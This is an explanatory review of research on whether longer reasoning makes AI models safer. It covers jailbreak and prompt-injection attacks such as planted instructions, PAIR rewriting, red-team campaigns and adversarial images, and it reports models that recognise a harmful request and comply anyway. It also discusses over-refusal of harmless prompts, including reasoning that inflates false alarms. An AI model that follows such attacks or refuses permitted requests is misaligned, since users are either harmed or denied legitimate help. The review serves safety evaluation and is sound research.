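# Why reasoning length changes the safety of AI models, and which experiments can tell the explanations apart

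## The conflicting findings on reasoning length and safety

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, whose weights anyone can download. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the output of such a model into two stages. The model first generates intermediate text from the prompt, then generates its answer from both. The intermediate text is the *reasoning trace*, and its length in tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) is the *reasoning length*.

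In some experiments, reasoning models become safer the longer they reason, while in others they become less safe. The effects in both directions are too large to attribute to noise. It was reasonable to hope for safety gains, because longer reasoning traces had brought large gains in mathematics and programming, and a model with more room to consider a request might notice more often that it should refuse.

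These experiments mostly measure safety by the *attack success rate*, which is the share of harmful or adversarial prompts on which the model does what it should have refused or ignored. For example, it might explain how to carry out a robbery, or follow an instruction that a stranger planted in a web page (a *prompt injection*). A model that refuses everything would score a perfect zero, so a second measure, the *over-refusal rate*, gives the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

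The second measure can change how a result is interpreted. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open-weight models on thousands of harmful and harmless prompts, running each prompt 32 times with reasoning on and 32 times with it off. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set. No model both complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both kinds of request, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. Reasoning had changed only how readily the models complied in general, but attack success alone would have suggested that it made three models less safe and the fourth safer.

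### Ways of changing reasoning length

Developers of closed models usually offer an *effort setting*, a control that requests more or less reasoning but does not fix the number of tokens. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on short browser tasks at four settings. The average trace was 0 tokens at "none", 30 at "low", 37 at "medium" and 42 at "high". The same settings would presumably produce far longer traces on a hard mathematics problem.

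Wu and colleagues describe *budget forcing*, a blunter method in which the experimenter picks a number of tokens for the reasoning trace. If the trace reaches that number, the experimenter's program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning stage, followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer from its reasoning so far. If the model is about to stop reasoning early, the program inserts "Wait," instead and the model continues. This requires inserting text while the model is still writing, which is routine with open weights.

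Researchers can also make a model skip its reasoning. *ZeroThink*, a baseline in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models* (2026), starts the model's response with an empty reasoning block, so the model has to answer next. A similar method, *LessThink*, fills the block with a stock remark that the question needs little thought. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to keep to a length that the user chooses.

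Effort settings, length caps and empty reasoning blocks affect a model in different ways. An effort setting can change what the model writes as well as how much. A cap can cut off a trace mid-thought, perhaps just before the sentence that would have led to a refusal. An empty block may put the model in a situation that was rare in training.

### More effort, fewer successful attacks

In January 2025, OpenAI published the finding that started the debate. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) raised the reasoning effort of o1-preview and o1-mini, two models that OpenAI has since replaced, and measured how often attacks succeeded. The models had no training against these attacks and no warning about them.

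Most of the tasks had unambiguous rules, unlike real content policies, which have grey areas. The researchers chose such rules to test whether more reasoning helps a model apply a rule when it is clear what the rule requires. In the basic set-up, the prompt told the model to ignore any text between two tags and then posed an arithmetic or mathematics problem. The attacker controlled the text between the tags and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven.

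The researchers varied the strength of the attack as well as the model's reasoning effort. One attack filled the tagged span with many worked examples that all gave the attacker's preferred answer. Another used a second language model as the attacker, with up to 25 tries and feedback after each. A third optimised the numerical input vectors directly, which an outside attacker could not do through an ordinary interface. Stronger attacks succeeded more often. But with the worked examples, the success rate at any fixed attack strength tended towards zero as the model used more computation for reasoning. Attack success also fell to zero with more reasoning in most settings when the researchers planted instructions in web pages and asked the model to answer a question using those pages.

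The exception was when the attacker wanted the model to output the correct answer times seven. These attacks failed at the smallest amounts of reasoning, succeeded more often as reasoning increased, and then succeeded less often. Zaremba and colleagues attributed the initial rise to the model lacking enough computation to follow the attacker's instruction, which requires both solving the problem and multiplying the result. So even in the study that people cite for "more reasoning is safer", more reasoning was less safe over part of the range, and an experimenter who tested only that part would have concluded the opposite.

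The same study also included a test with human attackers, which is closer to what most people mean by AI safety than arithmetic with planted text. Forty red-teamers, people whose job is to provoke a model into breaking its rules, attacked o1-preview at five effort levels. The levels came in random order, and the red-teamers did not know which one they were attacking. They tried to get the model to violate OpenAI's policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm, and continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried each successful prompt on the other four levels, so every level was also tested with 80 prompts that had succeeded at other levels.

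| Effort level | Transferred attacks that succeeded | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

A successful attack took twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, and the share of transferred attacks that succeeded fell by nearly half, from 36% to 19%. But levels 2 to 4 were about equally hard to attack directly, and levels 3 to 5 were about equally resistant to transferred attacks. The transferred prompts also differed between levels. Level 1 faced prompts that had beaten levels 2 to 5, while level 5 faced prompts that had beaten levels 1 to 4. If prompts that beat a weak setting are weaker on average, some of the fall in transfer success comes from the choice of prompts. I would put more weight on the attempts column, which doesn't have this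 problem.

In that study, the effect did not appear where the policy was ambiguous, and it reversed for traces that ran unusually long at a given setting. On tasks with one right answer, however, it has also appeared in a model newer than the o1 models. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna 48 browser tasks in which a comment on the page asserted a false result or a false reading of the data, and tried two such comments per task. The attack succeeded in 34 of 96 attempts (35.4%) with no reasoning, 16 (16.7%) at low effort, 8 (8.3%) at medium and 7 (7.3%) at high. Most of the gain came with the first 30 tokens, and the results at medium and high effort differ by only one case. Part of the gain may just be better arithmetic, since the model also got four of the 48 clean tasks wrong without reasoning and none wrong at low effort.

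### Shorter traces, fewer successful attacks

In March 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found the reverse in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*. They tested three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, smaller models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. They capped the reasoning trace at 1,024 tokens, lowered the cap in steps to single digits, and finally switched reasoning off.

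On StrongReject, a set of 313 requests that violate common usage policies, attack success for all three models fell more or less steadily as the cap on reasoning shrank, and was lowest with reasoning off. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise harmful requests as fiction, hypotheticals and the like, attack success stayed high as the cap fell from 1,024 tokens to 32, and dropped sharply only when the trace was extremely short or absent.

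(A warning for anyone who looks this up: Chen and colleagues introduce the result as a "significant positive correlation" between trace length and "safety robustness". That is backwards. Their figure and the rest of their paragraph show longer traces going with *higher* attack success.)

Switching reasoning off sharply reduced attack success on StrongReject, from 70.9% to 3.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 32.3% to 3.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 53.7% to 0.5% for the largest. The exact levels depend on which language model does the grading. A different grader put the 8-billion model at 52.9% with reasoning on, about twenty points higher, but no plausible grading error would close the gap. Over-refusal is a more serious concern. The study's table of refusals on harmless prompts has no entry for these models with reasoning off, so indiscriminate refusal could account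 for some of the improvement. Switching reasoning off also made the 7-billion model much worse at mathematics, lowering its score on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 50.0% to 19.3%.

Other results on open models also don't consistently support the claim that shorter reasoning is safer. *SafeChain* (2025) reports that R1 models were safest with an empty reasoning block, but that forcing them to reason for longer than usual also made them safer than the default. Wu and colleagues applied budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens to a dozen open models, including R1 models. Resistance to prompt injection generally improved with the budget, rising from about 35% to about 75% for QwQ-32B, while results on plainly harmful requests barely changed. The range of budgets tested may explain part of the disagreement with Chen and colleagues, since a budget that starts at 100 tokens misses the region where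 success on WildJailbreak collapsed. It can't explain all of it, because the decline on StrongReject was already under way well above 100 tokens.

Closed models show hints of the same conflict. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy in Claude and OpenAI models, and suggests that it may also amplify concerning behaviour. VentureBeat, reporting on Anthropic's May 2026 system card, said that Claude Opus 4.8, used in the browser with safeguards on, had a hijack rate of 0.5% with reasoning and zero without it. Such a small difference is weak evidence for any theory, but it is in the opposite direction to the OpenAI result.

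### What differs between the two studies

The OpenAI study and the DeepSeek study differ in nearly everything that could matter.

| | Zaremba and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o1-preview and o1-mini, both closed | three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, all open |
| Prompts | mostly tasks with one right answer, plus some harmful requests | harmful requests, plain or disguised |
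| Means of changing length | asking for more or less reasoning | capping the trace or switching it off |
| Safety training | OpenAI's own, covering its content policies | whatever the released models had |

The row on prompts does not show that the attack success rate measures different things in the two kinds of task. In the arithmetic tasks, the safe response is the correct sum rather than a refusal, so anything that makes the model better at following instructions and doing sums will lower attack success. On StrongReject, the safe response is to decline, and a more capable model that does not decline is more useful to the attacker.

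Still, differences in prompts alone don't explain the conflict, because both studies used requests from the StrongReject benchmark. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 of these requests with 35 published jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's safety training), and the o1 models became more robust almost steadily as reasoning effort rose. The distilled R1 models became less robust as their reasoning grew longer. The remaining possible explanations are the models, their safety training and the method of changing reasoning length, all of which differed between the studies.

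Sample traces from the two papers suggest that training deserves a hard look. An o1 trace in the appendix of the OpenAI study, on one of the arithmetic tasks, opens by noting that the answer should comply with OpenAI's policies. A trace in Chen and colleagues, in reply to a request for a phishing email, opens with the model working out how to write one. More tokens of the former kind and more tokens of the latter kind could easily have opposite effects. (These are single examples chosen by the researchers, so they show what can happen and say little about how often.)

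### Candidate explanations, and why a curve cannot separate them

Researchers have proposed several accounts of what the extra reasoning does:

- *Intent inference*: longer reasoning helps because the model works out what the request is for. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, for instance, scattered the pieces of a harmful request through a long document and found that more effort led to more refusals.
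- *Distribution drift*: safety weakens as the prompt or the trace moves away from what training covered.
- *Loophole search*: longer reasoning gives the model more chances to find a reason why a harmful request is permitted.
- The *compute account*: extra tokens matter because they add computation, whatever they say. Its rival, the *content account*, holds that they matter because of what they say.

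In other explanations, the extra reasoning does little or nothing. The outcome may be largely determined before the reasoning trace begins, as Ri and colleagues argue, or a study may count harmful text in an exposed trace as a failure regardless of the final answer.

Suppose a model's attack success rate on *disguised requests*, harmful requests whose purpose is not obvious at first, is 40% when its trace is 100 tokens long and 10% when its trace is 1,000 tokens long. (These numbers are invented.) Intent inference could explain the drop, because the model may have inferred the user's intent during the additional 900 tokens. The compute account explains it equally well, since 900 more tokens mean 900 more rounds of computation before the answer. A result multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of its probabilities under them. Both explanations make a falling curve likely,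 so the ratio is close to one and the odds barely change. Measuring the curve at twenty lengths instead of two would make it smoother but would not help tell the explanations apart.

A useful experiment would keep the first 100 tokens of reasoning and replace the other 900 with *filler tokens*, text unrelated to the question. If computation explains the effect, and the model can use it without writing anything relevant, attack success should stay near 10%. If the model needs to work out the user's purpose in writing, attack success should return to around 40%. If it rises well above 40%, distribution drift becomes a serious candidate, because safety training covered very little that resembles a long run of filler. An experiment like this, where two explanations predict different results, is called a *discriminating experiment*.

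## Intent inference: reasoning until the purpose of a request is clear

According to intent inference, longer reasoning makes models safer because it gives them more opportunity to work out the purpose of a request. Suppose someone asks for a scene from a novel in which a locksmith teaches her grandson to open a particular model of front-door lock, with every step correct. A model that answers at once may treat this as a writing task. A model that reasons first will probably restate the request, and may then notice that the story doesn't need working instructions, though a burglar would. If it writes "the point of this seems to be the lock, not the story", it will probably refuse.

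Real traces do tend to have this shape. In *SafeKey*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) read 30 responses to harmful requests from a distilled 8-billion-parameter R1 model, and 30 from a version with extra safety training. Every response opened by restating the request. In 86.7% of the first model's responses and all of the second's, the next part was a "key sentence" that indicated how the response would turn out. "Hmm, this is concerning" tended to lead to a refusal, while a sentence that started planning the answer tended to lead to the model complying.

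The process can also fail between restating a request and refusing it. Zhou and colleagues collected 148 restatements from cases in which a jailbreak had succeeded against the safety-trained model. They showed the same model only the restatement and asked whether the original request was safe. It answered correctly 80.4% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 59.9% of the time. All 148 cases came from attacks, so a judge that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. In most of these failures, the model had already written enough to recognise the danger but helped anyway.

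### What intent inference predicts

If intent inference is the right explanation, longer reasoning should improve safety on disguised requests, but only until the model states the request's purpose in its reasoning trace. Better disguises should delay that point. The purpose of a plainly harmful request is clear from the prompt, so longer reasoning should change little, which is roughly what Wu and colleagues found when they raised the token budget of open models. Chen and colleagues' results for distilled R1 models are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because the models were safest on WildJailbreak's disguised requests with almost no reasoning trace.

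Over-refusal should not rise either. A model that works out what people want should recognize innocent intentions as well as bad ones, so if anything it should refuse fewer harmless prompts that sound alarming.

### Removing the sentence and supplying it

The most direct test of intent inference is to edit the reasoning trace and make the model answer immediately from the edited version. In one edit, the experimenter takes a long trace that ends in a refusal and replaces the sentence that states the request's purpose with a neutral one of the same length. In the other, the experimenter takes a short trace that led to a harmful answer and adds a sentence that states the purpose. Neither edit changes the number of tokens much, so a large effect would be hard to attribute to added computation.

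| | Supplying the sentence lowers attack success | Supplying it changes little |
|---|---|---|
| **Removing it raises attack success** | The sentence does the work, as intent inference predicts | The model needs the sentence, but also needs other parts of the long trace |
| **Removing it changes little** | The sentence is enough, but the long trace has another route to refusal | Intent inference fails for these prompts |

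The half of the experiment that removes the stated purpose is harder to do well. Reasoning traces are repetitive, so a later sentence such as "since they want to break in" may also reveal the purpose, and the experimenter has to remove that too. Letting the model rewrite everything after the cut doesn't solve this, because it may state the purpose again.

The nearest published design is in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* by Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025). They sampled five traces for each of 1,946 prompts, and five answers from each trace. In all four open models they tested, answers varied less once the trace was fixed, so the trace affected the answer. For each of two models, they then picked 32 prompts on which the outcome depended heavily on the trace, cut the traces after each sentence, and let the model continue ten times from each cut. In a distilled R1 model, the first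 few sentences, and often just the first, largely settled the outcome, while in GPT-OSS-20B it settled gradually.

They also supplied the distilled model with opening sentences for its trace. One prompt asked it to educate someone on committing identity theft with stolen credit cards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average compliance score over 15 runs was 0.00 when the opening included "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" and 0.98 when it began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft".

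One supplied sentence can therefore decide the outcome, but both of these sentences name the crime, so recognising it can't explain the difference. Perhaps attributing the request to another person is a first step towards asking what that person wants. However, a third opening had the model trying to figure out how to educate someone on identity theft, and it scored only 0.18, which fits that explanation badly. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the distilled model inherited associations between openings and outcomes from DeepSeek-R1, and a second model distilled from R1 responded to the same openings in broadly similar ways. The request was also a plain one, and intent inference predicts little benefit for plain requests.

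In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that manipulating a distilled R1 model's internal activations reversed its refusals more often when they also deleted the whole reasoning trace, so the text does help maintain a refusal. Because they deleted the trace as a whole, this result can't show which sentence matters.

### Training models to state the intent first

The strongest evidence for the supply half comes from models that do not normally write a reasoning trace. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) fine-tuned three chat models to write the intent of every request between two tags before responding, a method they call Intent-FT. The training data contained 100 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, each with a written deduction of the underlying request and a safe reply. For the two open models, it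 also contained about 500 harmless requests in the same format. The deductions stated the purpose of each request without labeling it safe or harmful.

All three models refused every harmful request in the test set when there was no attack, so a benefit could only appear on disguised requests. One of the attacks was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target complies. The table gives PAIR's success rate under several defences.

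| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 48% | 97% | 74% |
| Prompt asking for the intent first | 32% | 89% | 60% |
| Safety fine-tuning without stated intents | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| Intent-FT | 19% | 22% | 40% |

Two things besides the stated intent could explain part of the last row. First, Intent-FT came with a system prompt telling the model to "Ensure that the response always adheres to safety and ethical guidelines". Judging roughly from the row for safety reminders, such a prompt without the training helps Llama a good deal but Qwen hardly at all. Second, the ordinary safety fine-tuning used no disguised requests, so comparing it with Intent-FT changes the training prompts as well as the stated intents. Yeo and colleagues ran what looks like a closer comparison on a Llama model with no earlier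 chat training. They trained it on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful examples, with and without intents. The version with intents resisted PAIR much better and refused fewer harmless prompts.

Stating intents was not enough to protect the model from attacks. When Yeo and colleagues trained Llama on only the harmless examples, it learned the format but remained easy to attack. Attacks succeeded less often as the researchers added harmful examples. The model apparently also has to learn how to respond after it states a bad intent.

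They also came close to testing the supply half directly. They took PAIR prompts that had already succeeded against the original models, added the intents that the fine-tuned models had written, and ran the original models again. Attack success dropped substantially for Llama and almost to zero for GPT-4.1-mini, but only a little for Qwen. So a sentence about purpose protected two models that had never been trained to use one. But the comparison was with no added text, and PAIR tunes its wording to a particular model's replies. Adding an irrelevant paragraph might have broken some of those attacks too, and that control would be easy to run.

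This evidence supports the last step of the explanation, from stating a request's purpose to answering safely. None of it measures reasoning length, so it doesn't show whether models state the purpose more often in longer traces.

### Intent labels in reasoning traces

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, looked for statements about the user's intent in the traces of 19 reasoning models. They gave each model 1,128 harmful requests, then had GPT-4o split the traces into short segments and assign each segment one of six labels. The labels include inferring the user's intent, warning that the request breaks a norm, and turning towards a safe alternative. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators 89% of the time.

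"Intention Awareness", computed from these labels, is the share of responses in which the model infers the user's intent before it turns towards a safe alternative. Across the 19 models, those with higher Intention Awareness tended to give less risky final answers (rank correlation about −0.95). The smallest distilled R1 model scored 29% on Intention Awareness and 68 out of 100 on answer risk, while Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 93% and 3 out of 100.

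This strong correlation comes from comparing models that differ in size and safety training as well as in how often they infer intent, so it doesn't settle whether inferring intent makes answers safer. Better safety training would probably raise Intention Awareness and lower answer risk even if neither affected the other. The definition of Intention Awareness also refers to the turn towards safety, so part of its correlation with safe answers may follow from the definition. A more informative analysis would sample many traces from one model for the same request and compare those in which the model states the purpose with those in which it doesn't.

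SafeRBench also contains evidence against a simple version of the chain. On requests about cybersecurity and privacy, models often identified the attack and still gave some of the most usable harmful answers in the benchmark. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a strong tendency to help. Turning reasoning on made the mid-sized Qwen3 models safer but made the smallest and largest ones riskier.

### A signal of harm before the first reasoning token

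Intent inference seems to require that the model doesn't know a request's purpose until it has reasoned. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tested something close to this in Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on. They trained a small classifier to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones using the model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts it catches with the share of flagged prompts that are actually harmful, averaged 83.4 out of 100 across benchmarks and reached 90.4 on WildJailbreak.

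So for typical published jailbreaks, a usable signal of harm exists before the model starts reasoning. The classifier may be responding partly to style, since elaborate fictional framings are a clue that a prompt is a jailbreak. But the model could in principle use even a stylistic clue without first writing 1,000 tokens.

This is evidence against the idea that the trace discovers the purpose, but much weaker evidence against the idea that the trace helps the model use it. An external classifier can detect information that has little influence on the model's answer, and other measurements suggest that this happens often. In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts produced a clear danger signal in a model's later layers and still got a harmful answer. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports a similar gap in small chat models, which represented what a user wanted from a message more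 reliably than they acted on it. Writing "this person wants to open someone else's lock" might let a weak internal signal control the answer. If so, the remove-and-supply test should give exactly the result that intent inference predicts, even though the model had the information all along.

The reasoning trace may also add information. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) predicted harmful behaviour in seven reasoning models better by pooling activations over the whole trace than by reading them at a single token. But this information could concern the model's own plans rather than the user's purpose, and Ri and colleagues argue that the outcome is mostly settled early.

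The idea that reasoning uncovers a request's purpose is most plausible when no part of the prompt looks suspicious by itself. Mohammad and Bayazıt acknowledge that their method would miss a purpose that only extended reasoning can uncover. Fu and colleagues scattered pieces of requests through long documents, and those requests are the obvious place to look for such a purpose.

### Recognition or general caution

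The main objection to intent inference is that a sentence about intent may work as a warning, whatever purpose it names. A sentence like "The user may be trying to get around the rules" could make a model more likely to refuse any request, much as "be careful" might. Attacks would then succeed less often even if the model had inferred nothing about the request.

Counting safety-related sentences in reasoning traces doesn't separate intent inference from general caution, because such counts usually include both. *RAPO* (2026), for instance, uses a keyword list to identify safe reasoning, and the list includes "malicious" and "illegal" alongside "careful", "caution" and "avoid".

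Harmless prompts that look suspicious can separate better recognition of intent from general caution. XSTest, a widely used collection, contains such prompts, and Yeo and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to "smash" an exam. A model that recognizes intent better should refuse disguised attacks and answer the student, while a model that is only more cautious should refuse both more often. Ordinary harmless prompts are much less useful, because a model can become considerably more cautious and still answer them.

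Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, puts a number on the difference. Let H be the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses and F the share of harmless look-alikes that it refuses. Its ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Caution moves H and F together and leaves d′ unchanged, while recognition raises d′. Suppose a model refuses 60% of disguised attacks and 5% of look-alikes, and longer reasoning raises the 60% to 90%. (These numbers are invented.) If caution were the whole explanation, refusals of look-alikes would rise from 5% to about 27%. If they stayed at 5%, the model would have become better at telling the two apart.

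Intent-FT lowered false refusals on 250 XSTest prompts for Llama and GPT-4.1-mini compared with the original models, while prompts that combined intent analysis with repeated safety reminders raised them. Intent-FT also reduced successful attacks, and general caution can't easily explain both reductions.

The results in *SafeKey* are more mixed. Zhou and colleagues added training objectives that strengthen the signal of danger before the key sentence and make that sentence depend more on the restatement. The table compares the result with ordinary safety fine-tuning. The last column roughly estimates how high over-refusal would have gone if the method had only made the model more cautious. This estimate counts every response that the grader did not rate maximally harmful as a refusal.

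| Model size | Harmful responses on WildJailbreak | Over-refusal on XSTest | Over-refusal expected from caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 42.0% → 22.4% | 22.8% → 29.6% | 43% |
| 8 billion | 27.6% → 18.0% | 17.4% → 21.8% | 27% |
| 14 billion | 20.8% → 10.8% | 12.6% → 16.8% | 24% |

Over-refusal rose in all three models, so caution was part of the effect, but it rose less than we would expect if caution were the only cause. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections and were not matched for difficulty.

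The clearest evidence that reasoning can make models more cautious comes from Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*. They had models classify text as safe or unsafe, either directly or after reasoning. For a Llama model fine-tuned for this task, reasoning raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. But when they set the threshold so that the model flagged at most 1% of safe texts, it caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

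This happened because reasoning made the classifier very confident, even when it was wrong. In one example, a harmless prompt requested a 60-second video script about making money with AI tools. At the start of the trace, the model gave a 9% probability that the prompt was unsafe. It then considered people who might be vulnerable to scams, and the probability rose to 99%. No threshold can separate a mistake like that from a correct alarm. Across all the false alarms the researchers examined, the probability rose on average during the trace, although some rise is expected when cases are selected because they ended in a false alarm. The comparison at the 1% limit doesn't have this selection problem.

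This fits poorly with the prediction that reasoning about purpose doesn't affect over-refusal. The scam sentence looks like intent inference, but the prompt gives little reason to suspect that purpose. When Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to call a text unsafe only if it was at least 90% certain, the share of unsafe texts it caught on one dataset at the 1% limit rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. A classifier is also instructed to look for danger, whereas a chat model that is trying to help may speculate less about bad motives.

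A remove-and-supply test therefore needs harmless look-alikes and more than one kind of supplied sentence. For each prompt, the experimenter could supply its actual purpose, a general warning of the same length that names no purpose, or the purpose of a different prompt. If reasoning improves safety by helping the model recognize the purpose, supplying the actual purpose should make it refuse the burglar and help the student, and the general warning should have much less effect. If reasoning improves safety by making the model more cautious, the general warning should be about as effective against attacks as the actual purpose, and should cause about as many refusals of look-alikes as any other alarming sentence. (A later section combines this design with the filler-token test.) Because the purpose of a different prompt can be false, supplying it can show whether the model relies more on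 the sentence in its trace than on the request. For example, a model does so if it refuses to help with an exam after reading that the student wants to pick a lock.

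## Distribution drift: prompts and traces unlike the training data

Safety training gives a model examples of requests and good responses. According to the distribution drift explanation, this training has less effect the further the model gets from those examples. The prompt itself can be unfamiliar (*prompt drift*), which leaves the model without a reliable starting point for extra reasoning. The reasoning trace can also grow longer or stranger than anything in safety training, even if the prompt is ordinary (*trace drift*).

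Prompt drift predicts that longer reasoning will do little to improve safety on unfamiliar prompts, so it could at most explain why safety stays the same as traces grow. Of the two, only trace drift predicts that longer reasoning will reduce safety, so only it could explain why the distilled R1 models that Chen and colleagues tested became less safe as their traces grew.

### Prompt drift in attacked images

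The most direct evidence on prompt drift comes from models that read images as well as text. Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning protected o1 models against many text attacks but helped much less when attackers had subtly altered an image. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) notes that attack success fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning, and tries to explain why.

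One of their examples is an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. A vision model with no defences described it as "a colorful abstract representation of a person swimming". The researchers gave this description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked for a label. Claude chose "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. When the description came from a heavily defended model and mentioned a black bird, Claude picked the wrong bird with little reasoning and the coot with a lot.

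McDonald and colleagues hypothesize that extra computation at answering time protects a model more when its training data resembles the components of the attacked input. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis. The model can learn to read altered images and to follow instructions separately, then combine the two skills, so its training data doesn't need to include the same attack together with the same instruction.

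To test this, they compared three related vision-language models. The low-robustness model, LLaVA-v1.5, was never trained on attacked images. The medium-robustness model had an image encoder (the part that turns pixels into vectors) fine-tuned on lightly attacked images. The high-robustness model was trained on more strongly attacked images throughout pre-training and instruction tuning.

Each model had to name the shape, colour or texture of an object in one word. An attacker with full access to the model adjusted the pixels step by step to produce a wrong answer, such as "cube" for a football. The defence was an instruction to trust the text if it conflicted with the image, followed by a sentence such as "A round soccer ball sits in the grass", which the researchers repeated up to five times. The table shows how many steps the attacker needed, averaged over four images and three attributes.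 Pixel values run from 0 to 255.

| Robustness | Largest pixel change | No instruction | Sentence once | Sentence five times | Five times ÷ none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 1.19 |
| Medium | 64 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 1.37 |
| High | 64 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 | 2.49 |
| Low | 16 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 1.23 |
| Medium | 16 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 | 1.45 |
| High | 16 | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 | – |

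The ratios matter because differences alone can produce the predicted pattern. If the instruction made every model 20% harder to attack, a model that started at 25 steps would gain more steps than one that started at 6. But the ratios also rise with robustness, so different starting points don't fully explain the pattern.

But it is less solid than the last column suggests. Most of the gain came from including the instruction at all. Going from one copy of the sentence to five, which is the part that scales computation, multiplied the steps by only 1.03, 1.15 and 1.24 at the larger pixel change. For the high-robustness model, the rise was about 12 steps, with standard errors of 8 to 10 on each average. The order of the other two models also depends on the prompt's wording. When the researchers wrote "object" instead of "soccer ball", five copies raised the low-robustness model from 5.2 steps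 to 8.5 and the medium one only from 8.3 to 9.2. The high-robustness model still gained by far the most, from 13.8 to 61.1.

Using the smaller pixel change tests the hypothesis within one model, because it brings the images closer to those the medium-robustness model was trained on. That model gained 8.4 steps at the smaller change and 2.5 at the larger one, as the hypothesis predicts. As ratios, though, the gains differ only slightly (1.45 against 1.37).

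Repeating the sentence adds content as well as computation, and here the content includes the correct answer, so a model that follows the instruction can ignore the image. McDonald and colleagues tried random tokens instead, on one image with two runs per condition. The high-robustness model went from 15.5 steps to between 18.0 and 37.5, with no steady rise as the number of tokens increased, and the other two models gained almost nothing. The sentence therefore helped mainly because of its content, although the random tokens seem to have had some effect.

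### Does the pattern hold for written reasoning?

In the attack-step experiment, the extra tokens were in the prompt and the models wrote no reasoning. McDonald and colleagues also tested the three models on Attack-Bard, 200 images altered to fool other vision models. The models chose a label from 30 options, either immediately or after writing a description of the image.

| Robustness | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images | Ratio on attacked images |
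|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% | 1.17 |
| Medium | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% | 1.17 |
| High | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% | 1.18 |

Whether the gain on attacked images increases with robustness depends on the measure. The gain rises from 6.5 to 9.5 to 11.0 percentage points, but the ratios don't show this pattern. Error rates do, falling by 10%, 22% and 29%.

A fairer comparison is probably between each model's gains on attacked and clean images. The attack cut the low-robustness model's gain from 12.5 points to 6.5 and left the other two models' gains intact. Two much larger models without special defences also gained less on attacked images. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B gained 0.5 points, compared with 5.0 on clean images, and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B gained 5.0, compared with 10.5.

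The researchers then used budget forcing on InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Making the model reason for thousands of tokens produced significant gains on attacked images only after the researchers had fine-tuned its image encoder on such images. For a picture of a weevil, the fine-tuned version mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens. The original version wrote that the snout was absent and chose the wrong label.

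In this experiment, the researchers fine-tuned several versions of the encoder, each against attacks of a different strength. Training against weaker attacks gave higher accuracy on attacked images when the model had only one reasoning token, but longer reasoning then sometimes improved accuracy less. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible improvement. That is plausible, but it means that robustness from training can either increase the benefit of reasoning or replace it, and the hypothesis doesn't predict which will happen.

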